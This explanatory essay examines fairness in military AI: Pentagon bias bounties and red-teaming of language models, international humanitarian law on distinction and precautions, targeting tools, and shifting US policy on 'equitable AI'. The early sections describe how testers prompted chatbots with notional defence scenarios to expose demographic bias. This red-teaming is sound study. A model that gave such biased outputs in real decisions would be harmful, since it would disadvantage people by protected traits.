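# Fairness in military AI beyond demographic bias

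## What chatbot bias tests measure, and the rules of war

Fairness in military AI concerns how armed forces' software distributes harm, protection and opportunity among their own soldiers, civilians at home and the foreign populations among whom they fight. Formal testing has so far dealt mostly with demographic bias, or worse treatment of people because of race, sex, age or a similar trait. The US Department of Defense held its first public contest to find such bias from 29 January to 27 February 2024.

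The department called the exercise an AI bias bounty, after the "bug bounties" in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. According to MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), which reprints the official release, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sponsored it. The office's Responsible AI division led the work with ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI. The exercise covered large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, starting with open-source ones. Anyone could compete for a share of $24,000, with or without coding skills.

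In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, the first-place winner, securingdev, described how the contest worked. Testers typed prompts into a chat window connected to an open-source model. Each prompt had to present a notional but conceivable use of such a model by the department, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training or deciding which whistleblower complaints to escalate. If the answer favoured or disfavoured a protected class, the tester filed a report. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went on to a second round, where most of the prize money went to the top three. The winner submitted 150 findings. Among other things, the model favoured companies whose chief executives were men with English names, steered women towards human resources and men towards software, and discriminated against pregnant women.

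The experiment kept the prompt fixed, changed one trait, and checked whether the answer changed. In one test the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. Random choice would almost never produce this, so securingdev offered it as proof of bias, but a model that ranked candidates purely on merit would also repeat its picks. Repetition shows only that the result isn't due to chance, so the evidence of bias has to come from changing the trait.

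People also disagreed about what counted as a finding. The reviewers had no ready set of categories for findings, and they rejected answers that contained words like "might" or "likely", including one in which the model described women as likely to be caretakers in the home. In other cases they told securingdev, without giving a reason, that the client saw no bias in the output.

The Pentagon's bounty for biased chatbots used a fairly narrow definition of bias. In the contest brief, quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd adopted "the legal notion of bias", which they explained as "a disproportionate impact on a certain federally protected class". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* noted that the department has elsewhere defined AI bias more broadly, as systematic error that results from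 "incorrect assumptions of various types". A model that takes everyone with a rifle for an insurgent is biased in that wider sense, but the bounty would not pay a tester for finding the mistake unless it also fell more heavily on one protected class than on another.

The following winter the CDAO announced the results of a second kind of exercise, in military medicine. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health records systems. It used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a repost of the Pentagon's release, reports that more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models. They tested two prospective uses, summarising clinical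 notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot, and reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that these included bias "related to demographics", and that participants had worked with fictional cases instead of patients' records. The department withheld the names of the models and most of the detail.

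The figure of 800 is hard to interpret because it mixes biases with other weaknesses and comes without the number of prompts that participants tried. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often the models erred or against whom. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products. *Bias Datasets for the Department of Defense (DoD)*, a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, closed in March 2025 and stated that no defence-specific datasets existed for evaluating the bias of an AI model.

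### Protected classes and their limits

A protected class is a group that anti-discrimination law protects from unequal treatment. *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, a guide from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces American employment discrimination law, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information. The bounty's testers used a longer list that also included veteran status and military status.

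Lawyers distinguish between deliberately treating people differently because of such a trait and applying a neutral rule that happens to harm one group more. The second is called disparate impact, and it was the bounty's test. It suits software, because a language model has no motive for a court to examine, but anyone can count its outputs. The idea has since lost official support in the United States. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in programmes with federal funding. It argued that Congress had outlawed only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations into unconstitutional racial balancing. The rule applies to recipients of the department's money and does not affect military procurement, but it follows from an April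 2025 executive order in which President Trump made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

The Pentagon has moved in the same direction. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Its passage on "responsible AI", quoted by Defense One (2026), states that diversity, equity and inclusion have "no place" in the department and rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. Bias in this usage means a political slant. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) uses the word in the same sense when describing a July 2025 order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". It is unclear how the department would now treat a model that keeps choosing men for officer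 training.

But the dispute over disparate impact is largely irrelevant to the people whom a war endangers most, because these laws were not written to protect them. Title VI protects any "person in the United States", and the employment statutes protect applicants, employees and former employees, so neither covers a farmer in a foreign war zone.

Extending the statutes' territorial reach would still leave another gap. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 civilians, half belong to one ethnic group and half to another, with equal numbers of men and women in each. A targeting tool marks people as fighters partly because of their phone habits, including the use of prepaid cards, which are a common way to pay for calls there. It wrongly marks 5 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women in both groups. An auditor who compares ethnic groups and sexes will find no disparity, even though the tool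 has put 500 civilians on a target list. All 500 use prepaid cards, but no statute makes that a protected characteristic.

The phone card example comes from *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that draws on a February 2025 workshop with 15 experts. SIPRI's researchers also treat bias mainly as demographic, but the traits they name include language, culture and socio-economic class, which the American lists leave out. They ask whether a biased system would lead its users to break the law of war, whereas the bounty's organisers looked for gaps between groups.

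### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

That law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. It consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and customary rules. The central rules on attacks are customary as well as written, so they bind every party to a conflict, including armed groups.

Distinction is the most basic of these rules. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they directly participate in hostilities" (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2017). The parties also may not attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, or military medics and chaplains. A weapons depot is a military objective by nature,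 but a house becomes one when forces set up a command post in it, so an attacker has to judge a house by how people use it.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule gives no formula for weighing lives against advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and lawyers judge them by what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time. A commander who had good reason to think a street was empty does not break the rule if a bus then turns into it, but one who relied on a head count that predictably left people out is in a much weaker position.

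Precautions in attack make the other two rules workable. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, for example by using a smaller warhead or attacking at a different hour. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They also have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI argues that this duty also covers the design of an AI system, so careless selection of training data could itself count against a state, and that negligence may be enough for a violation.

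None of these rules depends on comparing groups. An attack directed at a civilian is unlawful even if civilians of another religion run the same risk. IHL does prohibit discrimination, which it calls "adverse distinction", but whether that ban covers targeting is disputed. A strike on a misidentified civilian is not automatically a violation, because its legality depends in part on whether the attacker took all feasible precautions. So an armed force could, at least in principle, kill many of the 500 people in the imagined town without breaking the law, and an auditor could certify that it did so without demographic bias. Someone who still thinks those people were wronged needs a notion of fairness that neither the law nor the bias test provides.

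### Who counts as a fighter

Distinction is much harder to apply in some kinds of war than in others. In an international armed conflict, which is fought between states, it depends mostly on a person's status. Members of the enemy's armed forces, who usually wear uniforms, are combatants. An attacker may target them whether they are firing, marching or asleep, until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker may target civilians only while they are directly participating in hostilities.

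Combatant status does not technically exist in a non-international armed conflict, where a state fights an armed group or armed groups fight each other. The treaties that govern these wars use the terms "civilian", "armed forces" and "organized armed groups" but, as the National Security Law Brief points out, leave them largely undefined. Lawyers have therefore had to work out who belongs in each category by looking at what people do.

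The best-known attempt is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* (2008). Under its central concept, the "continuous combat function", a person whose lasting role in an organised armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities belongs to that group for legal purposes and is no longer a civilian. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status*, written for people who record war deaths, compares such a person to a member of a national army, whom the enemy may attack at any time, even away from combat. A villager who joins in a single ambush, by contrast, regains protection afterwards. Someone who only keeps the group's accounts would remain a civilian under this definition, because bookkeeping is not direct participation.

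The guidance is not binding. The ICRC presents it as its institutional position on how to read existing law, and the United States takes a different approach. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's reading with the approach in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual.

This disagreement makes it harder to measure a targeting system's mistakes. In target identification, a false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system marks as a lawful target. If two legal authorities would classify the same bookkeeper differently, the same output is an error under one reading of the law and correct under the other, regardless of how the software works.

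Identifying fighters in ordinary clothes is also difficult in practice, because a camera can detect a uniform but not a person's function. Developers therefore have to rely on proxy indicators, such as phone use, movement patterns or the company a person keeps, which stand in for what they cannot observe directly. SIPRI gives the example of men who hunt, or who fire guns in celebration, in a place where the training data has taught a system to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy.

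### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The effect of such an error depends on the type of system that makes it. A decision support system informs a human decision, for example by ranking suspected fighters, estimating how many civilians are near a building or recommending a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A loitering munition can work this way, circling over an area until its sensors detect something that fits its target profile.

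Suppose an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system each misclassify the same hunting party. The weapon's error leads directly to deaths, because the hunters fit its target profile and the munition strikes. The decision-support system's error causes harm only if people act on the output. An analyst can first compare it with other intelligence, ask whether it is hunting season, and reject it.

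That sometimes makes decision support the safer of the two, but the safeguard depends on how well people check the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it. This bias belongs to the user, so even perfectly balanced training data would not cure it. Volume also weakens the safeguard, since a system that produces recommendations faster than staff can examine them invites what some critics call rubber-stamping. In SIPRI's analysis, people who act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and verifying the target further have breached the duty of precautions. The output is a probability and cannot replace the judgement that IHL requires about a particular person in a particular setting.

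Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how they can be used to assess proportionality. According to SIPRI, experts widely regard it as legally and technically unfeasible to delegate this assessment to an autonomous weapon, because it requires weighing unlike things in context. But armed forces can use decision-support systems for parts of the task, especially estimating who is present. Errors in that estimate can harm civilians even if the system marks no one as a target. If a system infers civilian presence from phone activity, it will undercount the residents of a poor neighbourhood with few phones, and the commander may approve a strike, or a larger bomb, based on that count.

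### Kinds of unfairness in military AI

Some of a military system's biases are deliberate, as when it looks for tanks and ignores buses, which is why the Pentagon's 2020 "equitable" principle covers only unintended bias. Unfairness can take several forms. A system can mark civilians as fighters because of how they live, work, gather or use their phones. It can also miss civilians, so that nobody weighs the harm to them before an attack. Staff can check some proposed targets thoroughly and others hardly at all, which leaves people near the poorly checked targets less protected. Commanders can use AI in ways that shift danger from their own soldiers onto civilians, or from some civilians onto others. Intelligence services can subject foreign populations to surveillance and automated analysis that would be illegal at home. Armed forces can let software direct medical care, supplies or promotions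 away from people with an equal or better claim to them.

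## Which biases a military system is meant to have

An armed force that promises to reduce bias in its AI has to explain which biases it means, because it wants to keep some of them. People use the word in at least three ways, and some of the dispute over the Pentagon's policy arises because people switch between these meanings.

### Three meanings of bias

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in the broadest sense, to mean any deviation from a standard, so anyone who alleges bias must name the standard. For example, they note that in the United States women make up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the general population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on what distribution of jobs would be just and why the gap arose.

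Some deviations are improvements. Danks and London imagine an autonomous weapon with an "ethical regulator" that stops it firing at apparent enemy combatants near a historical site under UNESCO protection. The regulator skews the weapon's decisions and may cause some missions to fail, but it makes the weapon conform better to moral norms. Similarly, the developers of a system for allocating health care might train it on data that show a fairer distribution than the real one, because a system trained on real data would preserve the existing injustice.

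Bias in this sense can enter a system at several points. The training data may come from the wrong place, as when a self-driving car meant for the whole United States is trained only on roads in Pittsburgh. The algorithm may use information that the law or morality rules out. Its designers may build in a distortion, often to compensate for poor data. People may also use an otherwise sound system in a setting it doesn't suit, or misread its output.

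*Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published in 2018 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this analysis to weapons. It gives the example of a weapon that works well on open terrain and behaves quite differently in a crowded city. It also describes a monitoring system that treats a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist. Even if every calculation behind that score were correct, the people who came under suspicion would be those the system had the least information about.

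Bias can also mean a neutral inclination towards certain objects, environments or behaviours, which may be intentional and justified. SIPRI's example is a weapon programmed to target one type of enemy tank. It is biased towards tanks but does not deviate from its designers' specification.

The narrowest of the three meanings of "bias" is unfairness to people. SIPRI's researchers use the word for a military system's systemic and unfair inclination, which is unintended, towards or against certain individuals or groups. By "systemic" they mean that the harm results from structural inequalities, not incidental errors. A decision support system is biased in this sense if incomplete training data cause it to recognise light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones. SIPRI found that states disagree about what the word means in principle, but always mean this kind of bias when they raise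 concerns about it in military AI.

Whether a system trained only on images of male combatants is biased depends on which meaning of bias is used. It may fail to recognise female fighters, which is both a deviation from accuracy and an unwanted inclination. SIPRI nevertheless sets the case aside because it considers missing a lawful target an operational problem that poses no humanitarian risk.

The word "unintended" in SIPRI's definition is more troublesome. It rightly excludes the tank-finder. But it would also exclude a system that a commander deliberately configured to treat every man of fighting age in a district as a fighter, although that inclination is far worse than most accidents of training data. The rule of distinction would still forbid attacks on the civilians among those men. The two systems differ in whether the criterion each one uses is justified, since an enemy tank is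 a military objective and being a man of a certain age does not make anyone a fighter.

### The Defense Innovation Board's argument

The Pentagon's own account of wanted and unwanted bias dates from October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the defence secretary, proposed five ethical principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The supporting document, *AI Principles*, explains the reasoning behind each. Under the "equitable" principle, the department would take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias in "combat or non-combat AI systems" that would inadvertently harm people.

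The Board acknowledged that AI researchers would normally call this fairness, but it avoided the word because of a Pentagon mantra that fights should not be fair. The department tries to hold an unfair advantage over any potential adversary, and the Board argued that this makes war less likely by deterring adversaries from starting one. A principle of "fairness" might have seemed to contradict that policy.

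The Board divided equitability into two parts, one of which was privacy. It argued that hiding personal information makes some decisions fairer, because similar cases then receive similar treatment. In other decisions, it said, a protected group may need different treatment, which hiding the information would prevent. As a cautionary example, the Board cited an automated formula that Idaho used to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities, without disclosing it to recipients. The formula relied on flawed data, contained statistical errors and produced disproportionate results for different populations. In 2016 a judge ruled that the programme arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights.

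The Board also said, citing Danks and London, that "not all bias is bad". It added that no AI system is neutral, because people have to choose the data, the algorithm and the measure of success. Some designers rightly give certain factors more weight than others. The Board therefore wanted systems "appropriately biased to target certain adversarial combatants more successfully" and to minimise harm to civilians and anyone else who should not be a target.

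The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat than in it. The department already intends to harm adversaries when this is legal and ethical, and doing so with AI "does not change the framework". But in personnel management and similar work, AI could cause new kinds of unintended harm to the department's own staff, which the Board described as "unrelated to life or death".

### Unfair to whom?

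The case for unfair advantage is sound, within limits. International humanitarian law (IHL) does not require an army to give its enemy an equal chance. A force with better sensors and longer-range missiles may use them against soldiers who cannot shoot back, and it does not wrong those soldiers by being better equipped.

The policy of unfair fights is about gaining an advantage over opponents, and civilians are not opponents. A farmer whom a system mistakes for a fighter has done nothing to forfeit protection, and would not benefit if the fight were even. The mistake also doesn't contribute to the advantage the Board had in mind, because it wastes a weapon and leaves the real fighter alive. The policy therefore explains why the Pentagon might avoid the word "fair", but it gives no reason to accept unfairness towards civilians. The Board did not claim otherwise, and in its "appropriately biased"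 passage it expressly asked for less harm to them.

That passage doesn't address how its two goals, hitting more combatants and sparing civilians, can conflict. Better sensors or intelligence can serve both, but once a system is built, its users usually have to choose how much evidence it needs before it flags someone. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters, a strict setting might flag 70 fighters and 200 civilians, while a looser one might flag 90 fighters and 600 civilians. The looser setting is more biased towards finding combatants, and it finds 20 more of them by placing 400 more civilians under suspicion. The Board's phrase doesn't help a commander decide whether that is appropriate.

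The Board's prediction about combat is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on the premise that the department intends to harm adversaries, but the principle is about unintended harm. In war, the people harmed unintentionally include civilians, whom the premise does not cover, and the harm they suffer is a matter of life and death.

Combat already comes with detailed law on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that law still seems to leave a good deal for a new principle to do. In the imagined town where a tool wrongly marks 500 users of prepaid phone cards, an armed force could kill many of them without necessarily breaking the law. This weakens the plausible argument that a new principle might add more in the personnel office than on the battlefield because the software that sorts soldiers' files has had less scrutiny. AI also increases the scale of a mistake, since a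 wrong idea about phone cards in a widely used targeting tool affects every case the tool handles, rather than only the cases on one analyst's desk.

### From "avoid" to "minimise"

The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020 but shortened the one on equity. NATO followed with its own principles in 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence did so in 2022. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. According to an official announcement republished by the 315th Airlift Wing, the declaration builds on the Pentagon's own principles and policies, which helps explain the similar language.

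| Text | What users or developers must do | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board proposal, 2019 | Take deliberate steps to avoid | Unintended bias, in combat or non-combat systems, that would inadvertently harm people |
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Take deliberate steps to minimise | Unintended bias in AI capabilities |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Take proactive steps to minimise | Unintended bias in the development and use of AI applications and in datasets |
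| UK principles, 2022 | Proactively mitigate the risk of | Unexpected or unintended biases or harms, including those that appear as a system learns, changes or moves to a new use |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Take proactive steps to minimise | Unintended bias in military AI capabilities |

When the Pentagon shortened the Board's text, it replaced "avoid" with "minimise", which is probably more honest, since no system is free of bias. But it also removed the words "combat or non-combat" and the reference to bias causing harm to persons. The adopted principle mentions only "AI capabilities", so a reader could apply it to a promotions tool without considering foreign civilians.

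The British wording is the broadest because it covers harms as well as biases. It would therefore apply to the 500 people with prepaid cards, whom a test for demographic bias would miss. SIPRI notes, however, that the UK is particularly concerned about discriminatory outcomes from algorithmic bias or skewed datasets.

All five texts cover only bias that is unintended or, in the British case, unexpected. None sets a numerical limit, such as an error rate above which a system must not be used, and none specifies how to weigh missing fewer fighters against wrongly flagging more civilians.

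In 2024, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay wrote a working paper on bias for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. SIPRI attributes to them the shared concern that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". On this view, a system can be biased even if it learns its data perfectly. If security forces have long stopped and searched one minority more than others, their records will contain more suspects from that minority, and a model that learns those records accurately will repeat the pattern. An engineer who understands bias as statistical error could certify such a model, but the nine states would consider it biased.

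### Hegseth and the end of "equitable AI"

On 12 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX's base in Texas, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", which he grouped with "other DEI and social justice infusions" (Department of War transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). He said responsible AI at the department would now mean "objectively truthful" capabilities, employed securely and within the laws that govern the department's activities.

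One of Hegseth's reasons was that ideas about equity "constrain and confuse" the military's use of AI. He also wanted models that are accurate and relevant to the mission, and he objected to those that "won't allow you to fight wars", by which he meant models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He based all this on his view that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite behave as people intend.

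The written strategy he had signed three days earlier turned these views into orders. Besides banning ideological "tuning", it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. It set a 90-day deadline for benchmarks of model "objectivity" and required the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line. It also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

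Parts of the new definition are easy to defend. A model that distorts facts to fit a political view, left or right, is a poor basis for military decisions. The definition also keeps the requirement to follow the law, which for an armed force includes IHL. The demand for accuracy could protect civilians too, since a tool that mistakes hunters for insurgents is not "objectively truthful".

Hegseth treated equity as a matter of ideology, but the 2020 principle of that name is about unintended bias, including plain error. In the passage on responsible AI, he gave no example of a system that the principle had delayed or made less truthful. Overall accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the principle. Suppose a tool misclassifies 1 per cent of the 9,000 people in an ethnic majority and 20 per cent of the 1,000 people in a minority. With 290 mistakes in all, it is right about 97 per cent of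 the time, and an official who looked only at the total would see no reason to worry. Someone has to break the results down by group to find the problem, and staff may hesitate to do that when their secretary has declared the era of equitable AI over.

Critics focused on what the strategy leaves out. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use or the department's AI ethics principles. The article argued that under "any lawful use", AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, with no higher standard of human control over autonomy. Yet the strategy doesn't explicitly withdraw the department's long-stated preference for such control, so commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it. Another objection is that the law requires states to eliminate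 discrimination, which would make equity part of "lawful use", but this depends on whether the ban on adverse distinction applies to targeting.

The criticism about omission is fair, though an omission is weak evidence of repeal. The order to align existing guidance matters more, because it lets officials rewrite the older documents without announcing that they have abandoned them.

### Which principles survive

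Neither the January strategy nor the speech formally rescinded the five principles of 2020. Months later, people inside the armed forces still treated the older policies as part of the framework. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper on buying AI, describes the 2020 principles and a 2022 strategy on responsible AI as the department's ethical foundation, but notes that this framework suited a department at peace. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and the Biden-era Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy as authority. The "equitable" principle therefore seems to have remained official policy but lost the support of the people in charge of applying it. It was never a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive any requirement that rests on it alone.

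Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is the more important text for weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. Emmons (2023) reported for Lawfare that the update added the 2020 principle's wording on "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". This applied the duty expressly to weapons, which partly made up for the loss of the Board's reference to combat.

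On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The sentence on unintended bias binds the department until the 2023 version is replaced, but the memorandum does not require the new version to keep it.

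The memorandum addresses bias in a single clause, which bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. It defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "robustness", but not "ideological bias". This matters to companies because agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. For example, a developer might add pictures of dark-skinned civilians to a training set so that a system stops overlooking them. This makes the system more accurate, but without a definition the developer can't be sure that officials won't treat it as ideological bias.

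The memorandum mentions foreign civilians once, in the opening paragraph, where the president writes that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them. The operative clause on rights protects Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum therefore treats civilian protection as a benefit that good technology will bring, and creates no specific duty to check whether it does.

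Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. The White House said the directive burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disagreed. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the Biden directive came with a framework that banned some uses, required extra scrutiny of high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no equivalent. EPIC is right about the document itself, but Trump also ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days and to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. That policy could restore some of the lost checks.

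### Congress and civilian protection

Congress's annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed his strategy, requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. According to Courtney, the team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and "principles for the ethical use of AI". Because these requirements are statutory, neither the secretary nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive them. But the act lets the department choose the principles, and a list that omitted bias might still comply.

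In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth questioning the planned revision of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from harming "host nation civilians". He also asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary might manipulate such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to incidents that cause the United States to lose access to bases and airspace.

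This is a strong practical argument, but it does not apply equally to everyone. The government of a host nation, a country that lets American forces operate from its territory, can close a base after a bad strike, which gives Washington a reason to care about its citizens. Civilians in enemy territory have no such leverage, even though they are more likely to be near the target. An argument from fairness would have to cover both groups.

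Legislators have also proposed binding rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) reports one such proposal. A panel's approval does not make a proposal law, since both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. Until then, the 2025 act's duty to write ethical principles carries more legal weight than any proposal for stricter principles.

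### The UN weapons talks

The main international forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members have discussed autonomy for more than a decade without even agreeing on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. More and more of them raise the issue of bias, as the nine states did. But SIPRI found in August 2025 that the documents members adopt at their meetings did not include these concerns.

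The procedure is part of the reason. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus and to report to a review conference in November 2026. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can block a sentence. The United States had promoted language on unintended bias in its Political Declaration, but since January 2026 its defence secretary has associated equity in AI with social ideology, so other states can no longer count on American support for such language.

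The experts were asked to draft elements without deciding in advance whether these would go into a treaty or something weaker. Even a decision at the review conference to begin treaty negotiations would have left a treaty to be drafted and ratified. States therefore entered December 2026 with no treaty rule specifically on bias in autonomous weapons, and the only law binding all of them was the general law of armed conflict.

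## Whether the ban on discrimination covers targeting

The general law of armed conflict already bans discrimination, under the name "adverse distinction". This means putting people at a disadvantage because of traits such as race, religion or sex. The ban does not cover all distinctions, since IHL requires armed forces to treat soldiers differently from civilians. *Unveiling claims of discrimination based on nationality* (Dvaladze, 2023) treats "adverse distinction" as a synonym for discrimination in human rights law.

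Lawyers agree that the ban on discrimination protects a prisoner in a camp, but they disagree about whether it protects a villager whose street an air force is about to bomb. If it does, targeting software that treats groups unequally could break the law for that reason alone. Otherwise, the unequal treatment matters legally only when it contributes to some other violation.

### The rule and the people it certainly protects

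States have included non-discrimination in the law of war since 1864, according to Timmermans's master's thesis, *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature of the Civilian Population* (2022). The rule now appears in all four Geneva Conventions, both Additional Protocols of 1977 and customary law. Article 3, common to the four conventions, governs non-international armed conflicts and lists race, colour, religion or faith, sex, birth and wealth as prohibited grounds. Additional Protocol I adds language, political or other opinion, national or social origin and "other status". Both lists end with "any other similar criteria", so they can also cover grounds the drafters did not name, such as disability.

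The ban on discrimination is settled for people in the power of a party to the conflict, including prisoners of war, interned civilians and the wounded. It still allows what the ICRC calls favourable distinctions. For example, a military doctor may treat the most badly wounded first, but may not move a patient down the queue for being an enemy.

### The test for an arbitrary distinction

The treaties do not define adverse distinction. Dvaladze (2024), in *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, a discussion of his book with four other lawyers, recounts that negotiators thought the idea self-explanatory and also too complex and controversial to define. Lawyers have therefore borrowed a test from human rights law. In SIPRI's version, a distinction is arbitrary, and so prohibited, when it meets four conditions:

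1. It results in unfavourable treatment of the people concerned.
2. Those people are in a relevantly similar situation to others who fare better, so that there is a valid comparator.
3. The difference in treatment is based on an identifiable status or characteristic, such as sex, race or age.
4. The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

A camp commandant who isolates a prisoner with a contagious disease treats that prisoner worse than the rest, but has an objective reason. A prisoner of war who complains of discrimination also has to point to another prisoner of war who is treated better, because IHL gives interned civilians different rights.

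SIPRI also uses prisoners of war to illustrate the two forms of discrimination. A camp that denies some prisoners food because of their sexual orientation discriminates directly. A camp that serves everyone the same meals discriminates indirectly if some prisoners' religion forbids them to eat the food.

The identical meals do not fit SIPRI's list well, because the camp has treated everybody the same. Alexander Breitegger, an ICRC legal adviser who took part in the discussion with Dvaladze, words the test more broadly to include neutral treatment that has an unfavourable effect on people whose situation differs. This is important for software because a model that applies one formula to everyone would otherwise pass automatically, whatever its effect on a particular group.

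Dvaladze also concludes that discrimination does not require intent, and that stereotypes, long tradition and administrative inconvenience are not legitimate reasons for treating people differently.

### The argument that the ban governs attacks

The ICRC defines targeting as the use of force against people or objects outside a party's control. People under attack are therefore, almost by definition, not in the attacker's power, so anyone who wants to extend the ban on discrimination to them has to justify doing so.

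The best argument that the ban covers targeting starts from customary law. Rule 88 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary international humanitarian law (IHL) prohibits adverse distinction in applying IHL, which includes the rules on attacks. An air force that verifies targets carefully in one ethnic group's districts and carelessly in another's is therefore applying IHL with adverse distinction. Timmermans notes that, according to the study, nothing indicates adverse distinction would be lawful for any rule, and states do not claim it would be.

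Another argument for applying the ban to targeting rests on the treaties. Additional Protocol I describes its section on protecting civilians from hostilities as additional to the Fourth Geneva Convention, particularly Part II of that convention, where Article 13 rules out adverse distinction. Jean Pictet's ICRC commentary says Part II was meant to make belligerents observe certain restrictions in their conduct of hostilities. On this reading, the ban carries over from the convention to the protocol's rules on attacks. But Part II deals with matters such as protected zones and evacuations from besieged areas, and calling new rules "additional" to it does not clearly make Article 13 apply to them.

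Supporters also cite the preamble to Additional Protocol I, which requires states to apply the protocol fully to everyone it protects, without adverse distinction based on the origin of the war or the causes of the parties. This helps them less than it seems to, because the wording stops a state from denying protection to an aggressor's population but does not mention ethnicity or sex.

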